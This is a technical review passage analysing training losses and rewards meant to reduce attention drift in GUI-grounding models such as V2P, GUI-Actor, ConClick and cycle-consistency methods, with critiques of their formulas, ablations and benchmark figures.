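If distractors draw attention away from the target, a developer can try to prevent this by penalising such attention during training. In a coordinate-free model, this should also change the clicks. V2P ("valley to peak"), which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, adds such a penalty to GUI-Actor's training. A method from Amazon instead checks whether the attended patches contain enough information to rebuild the instruction. Both raise accuracy on difficult screenshots, but that alone doesn't show that attention drifts less, because a model can also gain accuracy by clicking closer to the middle of elements it had already found.

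### V2P's penalty on background attention

Chen and colleagues attribute wrong clicks by models like GUI-Actor to two faults in the models' heatmaps. The first, background distraction, is high attention on regions far from the target, which leaves less for the target itself. The second, centre-edge confusion, is attention that spreads evenly over the target or collects at its border, so the click can miss a small button even when the model has located it. Their method, V2P, keeps GUI-Actor's architecture and changes only the training loss.

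Let *G* be the set of patches that don't touch the target's bounding box. The simplest penalty is the attention mass on these patches:

$$m = \sum_{i \in G} a_i$$

V2P gives each background patch a weight. The weight measures how much the attention *a*ₖ on a target patch would change if the background patch's score *s*ᵢ rose slightly:

$$w_i = \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_i} = -a_k\,a_i, \qquad L_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{i \in G} w_i\,a_i$$

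The weight *w*ᵢ is negative because a higher background score lowers the target's attention. The printed penalty keeps this minus sign, so minimising the loss would reward attention on distractors. In the accompanying text, the weighting factor is the absolute value |*w*ᵢ|, and the penalty works only in that form.

Suppose the target has a weight of 0.4 on a single patch, one distractor patch has 0.3, and thirty faint patches have 0.01 each.

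| Source of the penalty | Plain penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036 |
| Thirty faint patches together | 0.30 | 30 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0012 |

The distractor adds as much to the plain penalty as the thirty faint patches combined, but 30 times as much as they do to the weighted penalty. The weighting is sensible because the distractor, unlike any of the faint patches, is close to being clicked.

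The full training loss combines this penalty with GUI-Actor's two losses, the next-token loss for the written command and the KL loss for the attention map:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}$$

### What the penalty adds to the existing loss

Chen and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that earlier losses reward attention on the target but do not penalise it on the background. However, GUI-Actor's KL loss already pushes every background score down, as the earlier example with the settings button and the bell icon showed.

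The plain penalty pushes in the same direction, but less strongly:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{KL}}}{\partial s_i} = a_i, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(1-m) \qquad (i \in G)$$

The factor 1 − *m* is the share of attention that isn't on the background. When nearly all the attention is in the wrong place, this factor is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect. The weighted penalty fades even faster, because its weights contain the target's own attention. If training treats the weights as constants, the gradient is

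$$a_k\,a_i\Big(a_i - \sum_{j \in G} a_j^2\Big)$$

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes down the distractor's score, before applying the multipliers λ. The left-hand example is the one above. In the right-hand example, attention has moved almost entirely to the distractor, which has 0.95, while the target has 0.02 and three faint patches have 0.01 each.

| Loss | Target 0.4, distractor 0.3 | Target 0.02, distractor 0.95 |
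|---|---|---|
| KL loss | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Plain penalty | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.025 | 0.0009 |

The KL loss corrects attention most strongly when it has drifted furthest and most needs correcting, but both penalties nearly vanish in those cases. A large λ₁ could strengthen the penalty overall, but it would still fade as the drift worsens.

The weighted penalty does have an advantage when the target already has a fair share of attention. In the example with the bell icon, two maps gave the settings button the same attention, but only one had a competing peak on the bell, which took the click. The KL loss is the same for both maps, and the plain penalty is 0.40 for both. The weighted penalty is about 39 times as high for the map with the peak on the bell. So V2P adds a stronger emphasis on single competing peaks to a loss that already discouraged background attention.

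### A label that peaks at the centre

V2P also replaces GUI-Actor's equal labels with a two-dimensional bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on the target. Chen and colleagues cite Fitts's law, which relates the time people need to point at something to its distance and size, and argue that human clicks cluster around the centre of an element. The width of the curve depends on the target's width *w* and height *h*:

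$$\sigma_x = \frac{w}{f}, \qquad \sigma_y = \frac{h}{f}$$

Each patch's label is the share of the curve that lies over it. The constant *f* controls how concentrated the labels are, and V2P uses *f* = 1.

With this setting, the standard deviation equals the full width of the target. A bell curve has about 38% of its mass within half a standard deviation of the centre, so in two dimensions only 0.38 × 0.38, or about 15%, of the label falls inside the target's box. As printed, the label therefore assigns attention to surrounding patches, where the penalty discourages it.

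The label can still produce correct clicks. If the target fills exactly one patch, that patch gets 14.7% of the label, the four patches sharing an edge with it get 9.3% each, and the four diagonal patches get 5.8% each. A map that matches this label peaks on the target, and GUI-Actor's rule places the click at the centre of the group. But even a perfectly trained model would put most of its attention outside the target. GUI-AIMA avoids this conflict because Zhou and colleagues include overlap with the box in their bell-shaped labels, so patches that don't touch the box get zero.

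In tests of different *f* values, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 rose from 91.3% at *f* = 6 to 92.4% at *f* = 0.5, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was highest at *f* = 1. Chen and colleagues say that smaller values give sharper peaks, but under their formula smaller values give broader ones. Almost the whole curve lies inside the target's box at *f* = 6, but only about 4% of it does at *f* = 0.5. Either the formula or the explanation must be reversed. If the formula is right, the model learned best from labels that extended well beyond the target.

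### V2P's results

Trained on the same data, V2P outperformed GUI-Actor mainly on difficult screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, V2P's 7B model scored 52.5%, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor, and its 3B model scored 48.5%, compared with 42.2%. On ScreenSpot-v2, the 7B models were almost equal, at 92.4% and 92.1%. On four other benchmarks, V2P's 7B model gained between 3.2 and 7.4 points.

Chen and colleagues removed the two additions one after the other:

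| Version of the 7B model | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| Penalty and Gaussian label | 52.5% |
| Penalty only | 47.5% |
| Neither | 44.3% |

The penalty alone added 3.2 points, or about 50 correct clicks out of 1,581. Adding the Gaussian label raised the score by another 5.0 points. The ablation doesn't include a version with the Gaussian label but no penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty still helps once the label is in place. Zhou and colleagues found that centre-weighted labels raised GUI-Actor's score by about five points without any penalty, so the label doesn't need the penalty to help.

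The results by target size, measured in squares of 14 by 14 pixels, are as follows:

| Area of the target | ScreenSpot-v2: GUI-Actor | ScreenSpot-v2: V2P | ScreenSpot-Pro: GUI-Actor | ScreenSpot-Pro: V2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 squares | 50.0% | 60.0% | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| 4 to 9 squares | 71.4% | 85.7% | 43.1% | 47.9% |
| More than 9 squares | 93.2% | 92.9% | 60.3% | 66.6% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the ten-point gain on the smallest targets, but it comes from ScreenSpot-v2, where small targets are rare. The percentages could be from groups of only ten small and seven medium targets, in which case each difference would be a single click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the gain was 6.3 points for both the smallest and largest targets, though the improvement relative to GUI-Actor's score was much larger for the smallest. All three size groups improved by less than the overall 7.9 points,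 so they can't account for the total. Either targets smaller than one square, which this breakdown leaves out, improved far more, or the figures come from different runs.

To find out where the gains came from, Chen and colleagues reviewed 182 ScreenSpot-Pro items that GUI-Actor got wrong and V2P got right:

| Fault in GUI-Actor's attention | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background distraction | 92 | 50.5% |
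| Centre-edge confusion | 65 | 35.7% |
| Other, or attention looked normal | 25 | 13.7% |

The 182 reviewed items are errors that V2P fixed, not a sample of all GUI-Actor's errors. GUI-Actor missed about 876 of the 1,581 items, so the review covers roughly a fifth of its mistakes, and the proportions may be quite different among the rest. The 50.5% therefore doesn't mean that background distraction causes half of all wrong clicks. V2P's net gain was only about 125 items, so if the 182 are all the items it corrected, it must have missed about 57 that GUI-Actor got right. The heatmaps for those items would be just as informative.

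The review also doesn't show which change fixed each item. Chen and colleagues attribute half of the gain to suppressing background distraction. In the ablation, however, the penalty accounts for 3.2 of the 8.2 points and the Gaussian label for 5.0. The label probably fixed some of the background-category cases too, since it can raise the target's peak above a distractor's even without the penalty.

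### Where V2P's clicks land

An independent re-test helps to separate distraction from imprecise clicking. In *ConClick*, Zhang and colleagues ran both models on ScreenSpot-Pro, came within a percentage point of the published accuracies, and recorded whether each wrong click hit another element:

| Model | On the target | On another element | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B | 44.09% | 43.83% | 12.08% |
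| V2P-7B | 52.25% | 41.68% | 6.07% |

V2P gained 8.2 points in accuracy. Clicks that hit no detected element fell by 6.0 points, about three quarters of the gain, while clicks on wrong elements fell by only 2.2 points. This fits with V2P mostly learning to place its clicks more precisely. But the same totals could also arise if some clicks moved from a distractor to the target while others moved from empty background to a distractor.

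The pattern varies by type of software. In scientific applications, V2P's accuracy rose from 48.03% to 57.48%, and clicks on wrong elements fell from 46.46% to 37.40%. In creative applications such as image editors, accuracy fell slightly, from 43.70% to 43.11%, and clicks on wrong elements rose from 43.99% to 51.61%. In these applications, V2P replaced clicks on empty background with clicks on wrong elements, which is worse for a user because clicking the background often has no effect.

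Accuracy is also a poor guide to distraction when comparing V2P with other models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which outputs coordinates as text, was less accurate than V2P on ScreenSpot-Pro, at 49.65%, but clicked wrong elements on only 33.02% of items. Across nine models on this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and clicks on wrong elements (rank correlation −0.12). On two easier benchmarks, however, more accurate models clicked fewer wrong elements.

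The failures that Chen and colleagues show fit these numbers. V2P often chose an icon that resembled the target but had a different function, and its attention was sharply concentrated on the wrong icon. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibrating attention may not be enough when the model gets an element's purpose wrong. In cluttered or unusual layouts, attention sometimes scattered over the whole screen and sometimes settled on a region unrelated to the instruction. A supervisor can tell from a scattered map that something is wrong, but not from a sharp peak on a similar icon, so training that makes peaks sharper could make these errors harder to spot.

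### Rebuilding the instruction from the attended patches

V2P's losses train the model to find the target, but not to relate it to the instruction. In *Look Where You're Told*, Kim, Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained only on positions can learn shortcuts, such as attending to superficial features that happen to coincide with the right location. Their method, attention cycle-consistency, tests whether the instruction can be recovered from the attended patches. It adds three losses to the usual training of GUI-Actor or GUI-AIMA.

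For "close the first browser tab", the model first computes its attention map as usual. The method then averages the patch vectors *v*ᵢ, weighted by attention, and passes the result through a small network *f*:

$$c = f\Big(\sum_i a_i\,v_i\Big)$$

From this single vector, GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, tries to write the original instruction word by word. The semantic loss is lower the more probable GPT-2 finds the right words *t*₁ to *t*_L:

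$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln P(t_l \mid t_{<l},\, c)$$

If attention is on a printer icon, the vector should contain little about closing a tab, and the loss should be high.

Next, the rebuilt instruction goes back into the grounding model, which computes a second attention map *Â*. The spatial loss compares the two maps in both directions:

$$L_{\text{spa}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, \hat{A}) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat{A} \,\|\, A)\big)$$

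If GPT-2 generated the same words for every screenshot, the model could learn to make the maps agree without learning anything about the instruction. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues block the gradients of the spatial loss from passing through the reconstruction.

The last addition is an entropy loss. Kim and colleagues point out that GPT-2 might rebuild the instruction from attention that is spread over several similar buttons. To discourage this, they push the entropy of the map towards a target value of 0.5:

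$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i, \qquad L_{\text{ent}} = |H - 0.5|$$

A map that divided its attention evenly over *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, patches would have an entropy of 0.5. Kim and colleagues chose a value above zero so that attention wouldn't collapse onto a single patch, but 1.65 patches is still close to one. A map that spreads its attention evenly over a four-patch button has an entropy of 1.39. GUI-Actor's KL loss doesn't penalise such a map, while the entropy loss penalises it for being too diffuse.

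Training starts with only the ordinary loss, because GPT-2 could learn nothing from random attention. It then gradually adds the three new losses. After training, the developer can discard GPT-2, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

### Gains and losses from cycle-consistency

Kim and colleagues tested four models, each with the second pass over an enlarged crop that GUI-AIMA introduced:

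| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor 2B | 86.24% → 86.71% | 44.59% → 44.78% | 52.48% → 54.43% |
| GUI-Actor 3B | 88.99% → 88.13% | 48.01% → 50.98% | 58.87% → 60.64% |
| GUI-AIMA 2B | 88.99% → 89.07% | 47.25% → 48.45% | 55.50% → 55.85% |
| GUI-AIMA 3B | 90.41% → 91.35% | 55.15% → 57.05% | 60.99% → 61.52% |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose, but most of the changes were small. The largest gain was on ScreenSpot-Pro, where GUI-Actor 3B made about 47 more correct clicks, but GUI-Actor 2B made only three more. On ScreenSpot-v2, GUI-Actor 3B made about 11 fewer correct clicks. The effect on icons was also inconsistent. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor 3B improved from 27.48% to 31.62% on icons, but GUI-AIMA 3B fell from 37.58% to 37.09%, so its overall gain came entirely from text.

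In the ablation on GUI-Actor 3B, rebuilding the instruction was the most useful part:

| Losses added to GUI-Actor 3B | Text | Icons | All of ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.70% | 27.48% | 48.01% |
| Semantic | 62.74% | 29.80% | 50.16% |
| Semantic and spatial | 63.56% | 29.64% | 50.60% |
| Semantic, spatial and entropy | 62.95% | 31.62% | 50.98% |

The semantic loss alone accounts for 2.15 of the 2.97 points gained. Adding the entropy loss gives a net gain of 0.38 points, or about six clicks, because the model finds more icons but fewer text targets. The entropy loss directly sharpens attention, so it should have made a bigger difference if sharper attention were the main way to improve clicks.

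### Sharp attention on the wrong element

The entropy loss contains no information about the target's position, so a sharp peak on the wrong element satisfies it completely:

| Attention map | Entropy | Entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% on two patches of the target | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 80% and 20% on two patches of a distractor | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 25% on each of the target's four patches | 1.39 | 0.89 |

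The map in the second row produces a wrong click but has no entropy loss, while the map in the third row produces a correct click but has a high entropy loss. During training, the entropy loss also reinforces whichever peak already exists. When the entropy *H* is above 0.5, a gradient step raises the score of every patch whose weight exceeds *e*^(−*H*) and lowers the others. In a map with an entropy of 1.39, this threshold is 0.25, so the step would raise the score of a distractor patch with a weight of 0.4, and target patches with weights of 0.2 would lose attention.

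The other losses have to prevent this, and the cycle can't always do so. A distractor with a different meaning should raise the semantic loss, because GPT-2 would have to rebuild "save the file" from a patch that shows a printer. But the cross on the second browser tab looks just like the cross on the first. Unless the patch vectors also encode which tab is which, GPT-2 can rebuild the instruction equally well from either. The spatial loss doesn't help, since it is zero whenever both maps peak on the same wrong cross. Only the base model's loss, which uses the bounding box, favours the right cross. V2P also fails on similar icons.

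### Whether higher accuracy means less drift

Kim and colleagues, unlike Chen and colleagues, measured the attention itself across ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Measure | Before | With cycle-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass inside the target's box | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| Entropy of the whole map | 4.22 | 3.46 |
| Attention per patch inside the box, relative to outside | 371 | 732 |

The maps did become sharper. Entropy fell from 4.22 to 3.46, which is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 32 patches instead of about 68. That is still far more than the intended 1.65 patches. More than 80% of the attention also remains outside the target's box, even in a model that finds about half of the targets. The model can still click correctly because only the strongest peak has to fall inside the target.

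These averages don't establish that attention drifts less often. Suppose a model gets half of the items right, with 25% of its attention inside the box on those items and 0.6% on the others, for an average of 12.8%. If training sharpens only the maps that were already right, from 25% to 34%, the average rises to 17.3%, the same increase as in the table, even though no peak has moved from a distractor to the target. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues could report the attention inside the box separately for the items the original model got wrong, and the number of peaks that moved onto the target.

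Neither method has had a controlled test of distraction either. Researchers could run the matched-screenshot test on a model before and after such training. If the penalty works as intended, an added banner or similar icon should take less attention and fewer clicks from the target after training.

### Putting the distractor into the loss

V2P's penalty applies to every patch outside the target, whether or not the patch is a plausible mistake. Zhang and colleagues instead train on distractors that models have clicked. They collected cases in which two models chose the same wrong element, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to confirm that it was wrong, and kept 4,292 target-distractor pairs. They then added the same number of ordinary examples.

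Their model, ConClick-8B, writes coordinates, so its loss can't act on the click through an attention map. Instead, they combine attention scores from the last token of the prompt, in six layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, into one score per patch. A region's score *S* is the logarithm of the average exponential over its patches, so that large elements have no built-in advantage. One part of the loss compares the target's score *S*⁺ with the distractor's score *S*⁻:

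$$L_{\text{pair}} = \ln\big(1 + e^{\,0.3 + S^- - S^+}\big)$$

The loss stays fairly high until the target leads by more than the margin of 0.3. For the map where the bell icon has a weight of 0.25 per patch and the target, the settings button, has 0.15, the loss is about 1.18. If the bell's weight falls to 0.004, the loss drops to 0.04. A second part of the loss ranks the target against the known distractor and up to three other high-scoring regions at once.

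| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy | Clicks on wrong elements |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.71% | 33.84% |
| Coordinates, random examples | 59.90% | 32.64% |
| Coordinates, the collected examples | 62.43% | 32.26% |
| The same with both contrast losses | 66.03% | 30.30% |

Ordinary coordinate training produces most of the gain in accuracy but hardly reduces clicks on wrong elements. The contrast losses add 3.6 points of accuracy and reduce wrong-element clicks by 2.0 points, a larger reduction than coordinate training achieved. This reduction is better evidence of reduced distraction than V2P's accuracy, although 30% of clicks still land on the wrong element.

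Attention also shifted towards the target in ConClick-8B, but Zhang and colleagues measured this only on clicks that training had corrected. Their result therefore doesn't show whether attention improved where the clicks stayed wrong. Training could also have changed the attention scores and the written coordinates separately, since both depend on the same parameters.

*Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* proposes training a model to make the same prediction on a full screenshot and on an enlarged crop of it. Its experiments suggest that models already recognise the target well enough but do not locate it reliably on crowded, high-resolution screens.

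### Rewards for attention on the right region

Reinforcement learning is an alternative to adding a penalty to the loss. The model generates several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers have tested rewards based on attention mainly on questions about images, not on predicting clicks.

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for correct answers and for the share of a saliency map that falls inside a box drawn by a person. To make the map, they multiply each raw attention weight by the patch's value vector and compute how much the result adds to the score of the word the model writes. A visual attention sink would hardly show up in this map because its value vector is tiny, even though its attention weight is large.

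A deletion test supports this choice. Gong and colleagues removed the 30% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured the probability the model still assigned to its original caption, on a scale where 100 is the full image and 0 is a blank one. The score fell to 50.3 with their map but only to 73.5 with raw attention. Raw attention evidently misses many of the pixels the caption depends on, so penalising it may suppress regions that barely affect the output and miss others that affect it more.

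Even a well-chosen reward can change something other than attention. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) rewarded a model when its attention fell on the objects it mentioned in its reasoning. The model mostly learned to write text that suited its existing attention. Its reasoning shrank from 230 tokens to 150 and referred to larger regions, which attention falls on more easily. To isolate the change in attention, Berger and colleagues ran the model from before and after training on identical texts. In the two attention heads that determined the reward, the share of attention on the mentioned regions was 46.2% both times. Across all heads of the same layer, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%.

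Two other methods use attention less directly. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to the attention distributions instead of the words. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to decide how much credit each word of an answer receives, by comparing its attention with the attention the model shows when given the correct answer. It doesn't train attention to match anything.

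### Penalising evidence instead of attention

In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent that writes its reasoning and a click position. During training, a program hides parts of the screenshot and searches for the regions that best support the model's output. A region ranks highly if the output stays probable when only that region is visible and becomes improbable when it is hidden. If the top region lies outside the target's box, a penalty reduces its influence. The method doesn't require choosing an attention map, because the program tests the effect of each region directly.

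The researchers collected 936 Android tasks and compared four kinds of training:

| Training | Click on the target | Main evidence on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 84.61% | 81.53% |
| The same, with pixels outside the target sometimes masked or blurred | 86.15% | 84.62% |
| Reinforcement learning, mainly for correct clicks | 87.69% | 76.92% |
| Penalty on evidence outside the target | 89.23% | 86.15% |

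The penalty gave the best result in both columns, but the differences are tiny. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 screenshots, in which case each step in the click column would be a single click. *Where Not to Learn* also reports only one training run per method.

The third row is the most relevant to V2P and cycle-consistency. Rewarding correct clicks raised accuracy by about three points, but the share of cases with the main evidence on the target fell by almost five. The model clicked the right element more often while relying on it less, though with so few screenshots this could be chance.
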